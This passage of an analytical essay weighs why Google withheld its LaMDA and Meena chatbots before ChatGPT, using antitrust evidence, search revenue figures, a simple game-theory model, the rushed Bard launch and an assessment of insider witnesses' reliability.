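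His account is also ambiguous about how a chatbot could undermine search. People might stop searching because the chatbot was so good, or stop trusting Google because it was so unreliable. The sceptics he describes expected LaMDA to keep making things up, which fits the second reading at least as well as the first.

The *Wall Street Journal* report that Fox Business republished has the same ambiguity. Its sources said executives had become wary of the risks that public AI demonstrations could pose to Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. The report traces this wariness to arguments over bias and accuracy and to Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, none of which concerned users leaving search for a chatbot. The sources probably meant, at least partly, the reputational risk that an embarrassing demonstration could drive away users and advertisers.

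Google's managers had heard the argument that chatbots could replace search. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that programs like theirs would revolutionise how people searched the internet. It's less clear how many of them believed it.

Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Google Assistant and later helped run Bard, told Kahn that unreliable answers had held LaMDA back. He said he had talked about the chatbot constantly for most of 2022, so he was not one of the sceptics, but he still worked for Google when he gave this explanation.

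Some former employees described a different effect of advertising. Praveen Seshadri, an entrepreneur who left Google in early 2023, wrote that the company lacked urgency because it had "a money-printing machine called 'Ads'". Another former employee told Kahn that managers expected new ideas to have such a large impact that almost nothing qualified. A chatbot earning $1 billion a year, a major success for a start-up, would have added less than 0.4% to Alphabet's revenue. Managers who thought this way could have neglected LaMDA without seeing it as a threat to search advertising.

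### What the antitrust case revealed

The US government's competition case against Google is the most likely place to find proof, because government lawyers could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. The trial began in September 2023 and lasted nine weeks, and in August 2024 the court ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist, according to the Department of Justice (2025).

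The ruling does not settle whether Google held back AI to protect its monopoly, as the government argued, or out of responsibility, as Raghavan testified. The court's later *Memorandum Opinion* restates its finding that Google had kept its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, which paid companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine.

AI was only "a blip" in the 2024 ruling, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, but it featured heavily a year later, when Judge Amit Mehta decided what Google had to change. He wrote that companies were developing AI products that "pose a threat to the primacy of traditional internet search" (quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*). He was describing the market in 2025, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, not what Google's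 managers had expected in 2021.

Some of the trial evidence bears on the motive, but only indirectly, because it concerns ordinary search rather than chatbots. In emails from February 2019, when search revenue was falling short of targets, Ben Gomes, then the head of search, complained that his team was becoming too involved with advertising. Raghavan, who ran advertising at the time, took over search as well in 2020. So advertising revenue could evidently influence decisions about search, and the executive responsible for search while Google was withholding LaMDA had come from advertising.

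The court also described a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. A company that finds its users unlikely to leave has little reason to release a better product quickly, especially one that costs more to run. This evidence fits Seshadri's description of a comfortable company better than the idea that Google deliberately suppressed a threat.

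### What Google was already doing with AI in search

Google began using its language model BERT in search in 2019, and by late 2020 used it for almost every search in English. In May 2021, at the conference where Pichai presented LaMDA, the company announced another language model for search, called MUM. These models mainly helped Google understand questions and choose which links to show. They left the advertisements in place, so even a company determined to protect its advertising would have used them.

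Google's direct answers are better evidence that it would accept losing some clicks. Since 2014 it had shown short passages from websites above the links, and Google Assistant read out single answers with hardly any advertising. Most of these answers were to factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, which few advertisers pay to appear beside. Google could have introduced LaMDA just as cautiously, by keeping generated answers out of searches that advertisers do pay for, such as those for car insurance.

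Google may have had its search advertising in mind. Reid told the *Journal* that Google had been demonstrating search products with generated answers internally since early 2022, well before ChatGPT. Google thought generated answers were most useful for questions with no one right answer, which it called NORA. The demonstrations show that managers had not banned the idea, but they put no revenue at risk, and a company worried about its advertising would want such a product ready in case a rival moved first. Reid was also speaking in early 2023, when Google did not want to look unprepared.

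Fear of losing advertising revenue explains Google's decisions about small trials less well. A few dozen researchers talking to Meena, or the few users of AI Test Kitchen, would not have measurably affected Google's revenue. Managers worried about search might have opposed even a trial because it could lead to a full launch, but none of the insiders quoted on these decisions mentions that argument.

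Sergey Brin's view that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough also counts against the advertising explanation, since managers who think a technology is minor have little reason to protect search from it. Both explanations can be true only if the managers underrated their rivals more than they underrated LaMDA. In the example above, waiting is the better choice because the estimated chance that a rival would launch is low.

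### Microsoft had less to lose

Like Google, Microsoft had a famous brand to protect, and its chatbot Tay had already embarrassed it. But its search engine, Bing, had never had more than 3% of the market, according to Kahn. Microsoft earned nearly $12 billion from search and news advertising in its 2022 financial year, about 6% of its revenue. It launched a Bing chatbot in February 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that month that any profit from search was extra for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its search profit.

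This contrast fits the replacement effect, since Microsoft could win users from Google and had few searches of its own to replace. But Bing had little revenue or reputation for accuracy to lose, while Google had a great deal of both and earned the revenue largely because people trusted its results. Comparing the two companies therefore cannot show whether Google feared that a good chatbot would replace search or that a bad one would discredit it.

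Meta, a third case, made its money from advertising on social networks, which a chatbot did not obviously threaten. It released BlenderBot before ChatGPT came out, as the advertising explanation would predict. But Meta had no search engine whose accuracy a chatbot could call into question, so its example also does not show whether Google feared for its advertising or for its reputation for accuracy.

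Timing also limits the comparison, since by February 2023 both companies had seen from ChatGPT how much people wanted a chatbot. Microsoft's behaviour before ChatGPT is more relevant. It obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, and a spokesperson later said it had begun testing a chat feature in Bing in India late that year. That test went further than anything Google offered the public before August 2022. Yet Microsoft did not launch a chatbot widely in those two years either, although it had little search revenue to protect. Something else, such as unreliable answers or doubts about demand, must have held Microsoft back, and it could have held Google back too.

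### What happened to search revenue

In May 2024, Google began adding AI Overviews, generated summaries above the links, to ordinary searches in the United States. A year later it opened AI Mode, which works much like a chatbot, to all American users. Search revenue kept growing, as the table shows. The later figures come from Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024), BestMediaInfo's *Alphabet posts first $100 billion quarter* and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

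| Quarter | Search revenue | Share of Alphabet's revenue | Generated answers in Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | $42.6 billion | 56% | None |
| July to September 2024 | $49.4 billion | 56% | AI Overviews |
| July to September 2025 | $56.6 billion | 55% | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| July to September 2026 | $63.35 billion | Just under 50% | The same, with advertising in AI Mode |

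The drop in search's share to below half in 2026 looks worse than it was, because Alphabet's cloud-computing revenue more than doubled in a year. The slowdown in growth is more telling. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed "lower monetization" in AI Mode, as Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reports. The next day Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*

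Schindler added that most AI Mode searches were ones people would not otherwise have made. Additional searches cannot reduce revenue, however little they earn, so if AI Mode slowed the growth of search revenue, it must also have cannibalized some ordinary searches that would have earned more. So far, search revenue has still grown, but more slowly.

Some advertisers have cut their spending. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, describes a marketer whose monthly spending on Google search advertisements for one client fell from $2,000 to $500 in a year. Google has nevertheless kept expanding AI Mode, and it extended advertising there to ten more countries in the week its shares fell. If Google withdrew AI Mode, some users would switch to a rival such as ChatGPT instead of returning to the old results page.

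These results are weak evidence of what Google's executives expected in 2021. The executives were considering an expensive chatbot with no advertising in it, when no rival was taking users from search. Google introduced its generated answers three years later, after running costs had fallen, and could choose which searches received them. Nobody knows what search would have earned if Google had launched LaMDA in 2021, or if ChatGPT had never appeared. An executive in 2021 could reasonably have feared a collapse in revenue, even though none followed.

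## What does the rush to release after ChatGPT show?

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Google's leaders decided to launch the kind of product they had withheld for almost three years. Google's caution had therefore depended on what other companies did. A rival's release might well have changed the mind of a company that feared embarrassment, lost advertising or an AI race, but it would not have swayed a company determined never to release a chatbot with serious faults. The checks that Google relaxed suggest that embarrassment mattered most.

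### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview to gather users' feedback. Greg Brockman, the company's president, predicted that it would get no more than one popular Twitter thread. But Google's plans changed within nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told four employees to redo their slides for a coming meeting on product safety. The executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, who had ruled on LaMDA, would attend, and Walker had to persuade them to give up their usual caution.

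The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, according to a *Times* report that Deccan Herald reprinted. The report also said that Pichai had declared a "code red". Pichai told Roose and Newton (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, "I did not issue a code red," but he also described gathering the company's resources to "rise to the moment", so he seems to have disputed the name more than the events. ChatGPT alone was probably enough to cause the code red, because newspapers were already writing about it in December, a month before Microsoft announced its deal with OpenAI. Government lawyers in the antitrust case later attributed it to that deal and Microsoft's plans for Bing, as Fortune reported.

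On 20 January 2023, the *Times* reported from a slide presentation it had reviewed that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google had set up a fast-track procedure called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check AI for fairness and other ethical problems to approve products more quickly. It also wanted teams that built AI to carry out some reviews themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman had gone ahead with ChatGPT two months earlier, partly in the hope of beating a competitor to market, although some OpenAI employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product.

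| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Google announces Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, for selected testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches a chatbot in Bing for a limited number of users |
| 8 February | Alphabet's shares fall after reporters find an error in Bard's promotional material |
| 17 February | Microsoft restricts the length of conversations with Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Anthropic releases Claude |
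| 21 March | Google opens Bard to people who join a waiting list |

Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Bing's failures were stranger. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *Times* columnist, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Mind Matters' *The Bard is Beginning to Sing* (2023) notes that its unpredictable and "creepy" behaviour soon caused concern. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, but it began to loosen those limits within a week.

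### What had changed in the models

Google released Bard with a smaller version of LaMDA than the one it had withheld. The company first said that the smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more users and collect more feedback, according to Futurum Group's *Google Bard Takes on Microsoft’s Bing ChatGPT Integration*. In March Pichai cited caution, telling Roose and Newton that Google should not release a more capable model until it could handle one well. Both reasons may be true. But in the same interview, ten days after Bard's release, he said Google would upgrade Bard to a stronger model "pretty soon", so the extra caution did not last long.

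Bard still made things up when Google released it. Employees who tested it before release found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash and that some of its scuba diving answers could have killed a diver, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal. One tester called it "a pathological liar". In April, after the launch, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that nobody in the field had yet solved the problem of false answers.

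Google did improve its chatbot before releasing it. Paresh Dave and Arielle Pardes reported in *WIRED* in 2025 that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the vice president for Google Assistant, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. Early versions produced crude ethnic stereotypes, such as describing a person with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor, and the team worked to reduce them. The chatbot, Bard, opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT. Some employees told Bloomberg that it had passed enough safety checks and was safer than competing chatbots. But 100 days is a short time to fix faults that had supposedly kept LaMDA from the public since 2021, and if that was enough, Google could have fixed them earlier.

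GPT-4 had changed more. OpenAI said that, after months of testing and further training, it was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content. But some members of the public had been using a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing since February, five weeks before OpenAI officially released the model, and this version told Roose to leave his wife.

### The reviewers who advised against Bard

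In March 2023 two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group assessed Bard and recommended blocking its release because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed that recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 *Times* report reprinted by Communications Today.

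Gennai disputed this account. She told the *Times* that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in research, product and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesman said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

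The two sides disagree about what Gennai did to the document, but in these replies she did not deny that her reviewers had advised against the launch. Google reviewed Bard, as the council's 2021 rule required, so it kept at least part of the procedure but became more willing to overrule the reviewers. Gennai's explanation also implies that Google can weaken a review by calling a product an experiment, because reviewers may not then recommend against it.

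By then, Walker had made the leadership's wishes clear to the council. In a recording that the *Times* reviewed, Gennai told her staff that he had called AI releases "the company priority" and asked the council for its concerns so that everyone could "get in line". Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

### What each motive predicts

ChatGPT's release is a rough natural experiment because it removed the risk of going first but didn't change LaMDA's faults. Fear of starting a race should no longer have held companies back, which is how Amodei explained Claude's release. Fear of losing search advertising revenue should also have become a weaker reason to withhold a model, because users could now leave for a rival's chatbot anyway.

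Reputational risk should fall as the public gets used to chatbots' mistakes, and Microsoft's behaviour suggests that it did. The company had shut Tay down within a day, but when Bing gave erratic replies, it limited the number of questions users could ask and kept the chatbot running. The change was recent, since Meta had withdrawn Galactica only two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. But the market's reaction to Bard's astronomy error suggests that mistakes remained expensive for Google. Google still released Bard six weeks later, presumably because its leaders thought that holding it back would hurt the company more.

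A company worried about the harm its own product might do should stay worried after a competitor releases a similar one. A diver who follows bad advice from Bard is in the same danger whether or not ChatGPT exists. Google's reversal is therefore strong evidence that it was not following a fixed rule against releasing a chatbot that might hurt people. A company concerned about total harm has a partial excuse, because the diver might otherwise have gotten equally bad advice from ChatGPT. But Google could reach many people who had never tried a chatbot, so it could not assume that Bard's mistakes would only replace those of other chatbots.

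The reversal alone does not show which of the other fears had held Google back, because all of them predict it.

### Why two companies may both wait

In a simple model with invented numbers, two companies each earn 10 from their existing business and each has a chatbot ready. If only one releases, it takes business worth 3 from the other, but going first costs it 5 because it is blamed for a new kind of mistake. Once both have released, mistakes seem normal and the cost to each is only 2.

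| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 7, B gets 8 |
| A releases | A gets 8, B gets 7 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by waiting and 8 by releasing, so it does better to wait. If B releases, A gets 8 by releasing and 7 by waiting, so it does better to release. B faces the same choice. Both companies can therefore wait for years, but once one releases, the other should follow at once, although both were better off when they were both waiting. Neither will then go back to waiting alone, because its payoff would fall from 8 to 7.

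A company will generally wait at first and release later if the business at stake outweighs the drawbacks of going second but not those of going first. The drawbacks of going first could be a scandal, lost advertising or guilt over starting a race. All three shrink after a rival's release, so a company's switch from waiting to releasing doesn't show which of them had held it back.

A company's concern about the harm its own release would do works differently, because the harm counts the same whether the company releases first or second. Suppose the company subtracts 5 for that harm in both cases. It won't go first, and it won't follow a rival either, since releasing would leave it with 5 and waiting would leave it with 7. But it may follow if the rival's success shows that more business is at stake than it had thought. If it now stands to lose 6 by waiting, releasing is the better choice,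 since waiting would leave it with 4 and releasing would still leave it with 5.

This exception may apply to Google, because ChatGPT removed the risk of going first and also showed how much people wanted a chatbot. Pichai told Roose and Newton that users' enthusiasm had been a surprise, and that Google had perhaps focused more on where such models go wrong. Google's leaders may have cared about harm enough to give up a small opportunity but not a large one, so the reversal does not prove that they never cared.

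Some company still has to release first. A start-up with no famous brand might lose only 1 by doing so, in which case releasing alone earns it 12 and it has no reason to wait. A company may also release first because it expects its rival to release. With the numbers in the table, it should do so if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to release. Altman's hope of beating a competitor fits this. Pichai apparently wasn't worried that OpenAI would release first, since he didn't name it when an interviewer asked him in September 2022 who Google's competitors were.

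Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers a more ambitious model, in which two firms' products improve with time but the first to release takes a larger share of the market. Qi concludes that both firms release too early, but this central result contradicts an earlier step in the paper. Qi first shows that the firms cannot both settle on the same early date, because either could gain by releasing slightly sooner, and then has them both release on such a date. A corrected version would probably have one firm lead and the other follow later. That version could help explain why OpenAI hurried, but not why Google kept LaMDA back for 18 months, because it would still assume that releasing first always wins a larger share and has no added drawback.

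### Which checks Google relaxed

Google's choices about individual checks are more informative than the reversal. The first two rows of the table come from a December 2022 meeting at which, according to Insurance Journal, Gennai told her staff that some compromises might be necessary. The other two come from the slides described in the report that Deccan Herald reprinted.

| What Google checked | Standard after ChatGPT |
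|---|---|
| Child safety | A score of 100%, as before |
| Fairness | Perhaps 80% or 85%, where staff might have wanted 99% |
| Facts, safety and misinformation in a chatbot for search | Priorities to get right |
| Hate, danger and misinformation in other products | Google would try to curb them rather than prevent them |

The child-safety standard shows that Google had limits on what it would release, but safety, reputation and business interest would each give a company reason to keep that standard. Harm to children is among the worst things a chatbot could cause, and it would also lead to some of the worst scandals and lawsuits. The difference between Google's standards for search and for other products is better evidence of its motives. Google could argue that search needed the stricter standard because its errors reach more people, but a dangerous answer is no safer when it comes from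 a separate chatbot. Search was also where Google's reputation for accuracy and its advertising revenue were both at stake.

Google also distinguished Bard from search. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told employees on 2 March that "Bard is not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). He admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like search. The distinction therefore did little to protect a user who trusted a false answer, but it let Google avoid presenting that answer as a search result.

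Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. The label may have made some users more careful, but if the employees were right, its main purpose was to change how people judged Google's mistakes. A company worried mostly about harm or lost advertising would have cared little about that. This is the best evidence from these months that reputation had been a large part of Google's reason for withholding its models.

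Pichai's later account fits this explanation. NDTV reported that he said in October 2025 that Google had not got its chatbot to a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product", and that when ChatGPT appeared he knew "the window had shifted". He was describing what the public would accept from Google in particular. He also said Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway. That is possible, but the December slides still included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the tightly restricted testing app, among the products for May 2023.

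The rush also makes legal exposure a less likely explanation for the earlier withholding. No court ruling between November and March had reduced the legal risk of releasing a chatbot, and Google's top lawyer was the executive who told the council to hurry. A company afraid of lawsuits would have waited to see what happened to OpenAI.

### What happened to Google's research papers

Google became more secretive about its research while becoming less cautious about products. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside Google, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, Google would release a paper only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, as Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public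 AI research releases as competition heats up* explains.

The policy came after the race had begun, so fear of starting one cannot explain it. Its terms suggest a commercial purpose, because waiting to publish a method until it is in a product gives Google a head start but does not make a dangerous method safe.

The restrictions later became tighter. Google now waits six months to publish papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which cites the *Financial Times*. A current researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine Google publishing the Transformer paper today. A six-month delay gives Google a useful lead over a competitor, but it would do little to keep a dangerous technique from people who might misuse it.

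## How reliable are the insider accounts?

The insider accounts are fairly reliable about which worries people at these companies had, but much less reliable about which worry led the companies to withhold models. Of the eight main witnesses, only Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei certainly had the power to make the decision they describe. All of the witnesses except Blake Lemoine, who first spoke publicly about LaMDA in June 2022, gave their explanations after ChatGPT had shown how much people wanted a chatbot.

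| Witness | Role before ChatGPT | Part in the decision | When they explained it | What their version might gain them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI division | Probably some | December 2022, August 2026 | Calmer staff; later, a better record |
| Sundar Pichai | Google's chief executive | Yes | March 2023, October 2025, April 2026 | A costly delay looks responsible |
| Sergey Brin | Google co-founder, retired in 2019 | Probably little | December 2025 | Google's recovery followed his return |
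| Noam Shazeer | Engineer on Meena and LaMDA | Asked for a release | 2023 | Interest in his start-up, Character.AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | DeepMind co-founder, at Google until January 2022 | Argued for a launch | 2024 or later | Credit for foresight; a rival looks timid |
| Blake Lemoine | Engineer who tested LaMDA | None | 2022 and 2023 | Vindication after Google fired him |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher at Google | None known | 2023 to 2025 | Goodwill toward a former employer |
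| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Yes | 2024, February 2026 | A name for putting safety before profit |

The last column is inferred from each person's position, and people with something to gain may still be telling the truth. The column is most useful for comparing witnesses. People with ties to Google tend to make the delay look careful, while people who left for a competitor tend to make it look timid. Yet Dean, Brin and Hinton all mentioned Google's reputation or its fear of embarrassing answers, and so did Shazeer, who was running a competitor. Their agreement is some evidence for this explanation, since they had different reasons to shape the story. It is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be, because Dean, Hinton and Shazeer had worked in the same research group and may have picked up the explanation from the same colleagues.

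The witnesses who say Google was protecting its business are less varied. Suleyman was working for Microsoft when he recalled Google's fears for its search business, and a newer witness, Thibault Sottiaux, runs OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Sottiaux wrote in 2026 that he had been on a Google team that built something close to ChatGPT, called LMChat, a year early. Jay (2026) reports in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* that Sottiaux said Google was too nervous to release it and did not allow DeepMind to launch products that might hurt Google's business.

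If Sottiaux is right, Google had a standing rule to protect its business from its own laboratory. But a company's business includes its reputation. In retelling the account, Jay takes "business" to mean search, though the quoted post doesn't limit it to that. Sottiaux mainly built computing tools for DeepMind's researchers, so he probably learned the reason for the rule from managers.

Insiders also disagree about what Google would have done if ChatGPT had never appeared. Pichai has said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Gaurav Nemade, the product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, is convinced Google would have kept withholding it. Nemade was no longer on the project in 2022, and Pichai has an obvious interest in his version. A launch plan dated before December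 2022 would support Pichai, but he has not published one.

### Did Hinton change his story?

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton called Google a "proper steward" of AI, which sounds like praise for its ethics. The original interviews show that he also mentioned reputation within days of that remark, so it does not necessarily conflict with his 2025 account, which put Google's caution down to fear for its reputation.

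The phrase "proper steward" comes from an interview in *The New York Times* on 1 May 2023. The reporter, Metz, quoted only those two words from Hinton's description of Google. Metz paraphrased the rest of the sentence, about Google being careful not to release something that might cause harm, so Hinton may not have put the motive that way. Metz also wrote that Google had behaved like this only "until last year". *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) left out that limit when summarising the interview the same day, though the omission did little harm because Hinton also defended Google's later releases.

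Hinton spoke at a conference two days after the article appeared, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said there that Google had been careful because it did not want to damage its reputation and because it knew there could be bad consequences, according to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He added that such restraint "can only happen if there's a single leader". That week he also told Hern (2023) of *The Guardian*, in an interview that Technology Times reposted, that Google had shared the usual worries about AI and had a good name to protect, and that he thought its decision fair and responsible.

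By 2025 Hinton was giving only one of the reasons, reputation. In June he told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that Google had not released its chatbots "possibly because they were worried about their reputation", according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). He said OpenAI had no reputation to lose and could take the gamble. In December he connected Google's worry with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, according to Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI*. He had dropped the "possibly" by then, although he had presumably learned nothing new about the decision since June.

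These statements don't contradict each other, because "proper steward" describes what Google did and reputation is a reason for doing it. Hinton made a similar distinction in May 2023, when he said that Google was behaving as responsibly as one could expect under capitalism but was legally obliged to serve its shareholders (Fortune, 2023). His emphasis changed. He may have come to think that concern about harm mattered less, or he may just have been giving a shorter answer.

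Hinton's evidence is weaker than his fame suggests. He said that Google let him work on almost whatever he liked, including ways of compressing large models into small ones. He had seen its chatbots before ChatGPT came out, but he has not described taking part in any decision about releasing them. He was also well disposed toward Google. He told The Spectator Australia (*'We may be history'*, 2023) that he had left partly because his praise for the company would be more credible from outside. But goodwill cannot explain everything he said, because he gave the explanation less flattering to Google in December 2025, just before the company announced a gift of 10 million Canadian dollars toward a university chair in his name.

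### How honest witnesses go wrong

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects nearly every account of LaMDA. An interviewer who asks why Google did not release a product like ChatGPT first assumes that somebody at Google recognised the product and turned it down. Many executives may not have thought about it much.

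Sottiaux's post illustrates the problem. He was replying to an engineer who remembered Dean saying in an old interview that Google had had an internal chatbot, but that people there saw little reason to use it instead of Google search. That second-hand memory suggests indifference. Sottiaux's phrase about a ChatGPT one year early suggests a missed triumph, and nobody could have used that phrase in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Suleyman's account includes both elements. He said he had been desperate to release LaMDA, but that others at Google "just couldn't get their heads around it", as ITPro quotes him. If they couldn't see what LaMDA was for, they had little reason to fear that it would ruin Google's business.

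Hindsight can also make a sacrifice look larger than it did at the time, as with Amodei's remark that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

A witness can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing the most flattering of several true reasons. In August 2026 Dean, by then Google's former chief scientist, said that the early chatbot was not always accurate by the standards of search and had some safety issues, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). He had listed much the same faults for Google's employees in December 2022, so his recollection seems consistent. But a company can worry about such faults because they hurt people or because they embarrass the company, and Dean's list does not show which concern was stronger.

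The reason that sounds most flattering depends on the audience. Shazeer's company had raised nearly $200 million by April 2023, according to Business Insider (2023), and its backers would have liked to hear that large companies were too nervous about their brands to launch anything fun. Amodei's customers include businesses that want a careful supplier. These interests don't make either man's explanation wrong, but each would have had reason to offer his even if it were only a small part of the truth.

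The hardest problem is that a company's leaders and its reviewers can have different motives. Nemade said that Google refused to release Meena because it failed the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. That may be what the reviewers thought, but the leaders may have accepted their advice because waiting did the business little harm while nobody else had a successful chatbot. When waiting began to threaten the business, senior executives approved Bard although two reviewers had recommended blocking it. One witness could therefore be right that Google thought the chatbot was unsafe, and another right that Google feared embarrassment, because they were describing different people. Most witnesses saw only one level of the company but attributed its motives to Google as a whole.

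Such a gap was less likely at Anthropic because the company was small. Even so, Amodei remembers fearing a race, while other founders remember that they hadn't decided whether to make a product.

### Why admissions and old documents deserve more weight

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the person who makes it. American courts sometimes accept such statements second-hand when the speaker cannot testify, because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Ilya Sutskever made such an admission when he said that competition was a bigger reason than safety for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4.

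An insider's admission is more credible when it reflects badly on the speaker. Brin said that Google had underinvested in AI and not taken it seriously enough "eight years ago when we published the transformer paper", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. He was president of Google's parent company in 2017, so he was criticising his own work. His other remark, that Google was too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things, deserves less weight. He had retired in 2019, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) recounts, before Google turned down the Meena trial. He was also speaking in December 2025, when Google's newest models were winning wide praise, so admitting that the company had been slow could do it little harm.

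A document from the time has a different advantage, because its author did not know how things would turn out. Google's post about Meena in January 2020 cannot have been an excuse for losing to ChatGPT. But Google was writing for the public, and had as much reason to choose a flattering explanation as Pichai did later. Private documents are better evidence. In 2019, Google's head of search complained in emails to colleagues that his team was getting too involved with advertising, and the emails became public only because of a court case. Nobody has published a comparable email about LaMDA, or one from 2022 about Claude.

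### Testing rival explanations of one event

Historians and political scientists can use process tracing to explain an event that happened only once. They work out what evidence each rival explanation should have left, then look for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the method's main tests in 1997. The tests differ in how much a researcher learns from finding a piece of evidence and from failing to find it.

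A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens an explanation, but passing shows only that it remains possible. Suppose Google withheld LaMDA because it would not release any chatbot that gave dangerous advice. Google should then have held Bard back until Bard stopped giving such advice. It released Bard while the chatbot still gave dangerous advice, so this explanation fails the test.

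The advertising explanation also faces a hoop test, which it narrowly passes. Somebody with power over LaMDA must have believed, before ChatGPT, that a good chatbot would draw people away from search. Suleyman's memory of the sceptics partly meets this requirement, though he did not say that they made the decision. Hinton's interview in June 2025 is slight evidence against it. When the host said that people were talking about chatbots cannibalizing Google's search business, Hinton answered, "There is now. Yes." He apparently did not remember such talk from his time at Google, but a researcher with no part in business decisions could easily have missed it.

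A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true. Finding it almost settles the matter, but not finding it usually proves little. One example would be a 2021 email in which a Google executive opposed a trial of LaMDA because of lost advertising. The absence of such an email counts a little more than usual here because the government had access to Google's internal documents in the antitrust case.

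Anthropic's March 2023 remark about the narrowing gap between Claude and the best public models fits few motives for withholding Claude other than fear of a race. The remark would be nearly conclusive evidence if Anthropic had written it in the summer of 2022. But by March 2023 its leaders already knew about ChatGPT, and they could have come up with this reason after the fact.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes these comparisons exact. It multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true to how likely it would be if the explanation were false. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a historian starts with even odds, or 50%, that fear for its reputation was a but-for motive in Google's refusal to release Meena. The historian thinks there was a 60% chance that Dean would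 talk about reputational risk in December 2022 if it was, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The ratio is 3, so the odds become three to one, or 75%.

If Shazeer reached his view on brand risk separately, his remark might have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the odds to six to one, or about 86%. If he was partly repeating what he had heard from Dean's division, the ratio might be only 1.2, and the probability would be about 78%.

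By the same arithmetic, a company's official explanation is weak evidence of its motive. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of citing safety if that was its motive, and an 80% chance if it had a different one. A reader who thought the safety explanation was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to only about 53%.

### Findings for each company

In the table, a motive has strong support if the company's conduct fits it and there is evidence for it from admissions, documents written at the time, or witnesses with different interests. It has moderate support if there is some good evidence, but the conduct fits another motive about as well. It has weak support if there is little evidence beyond theory or scattered remarks.

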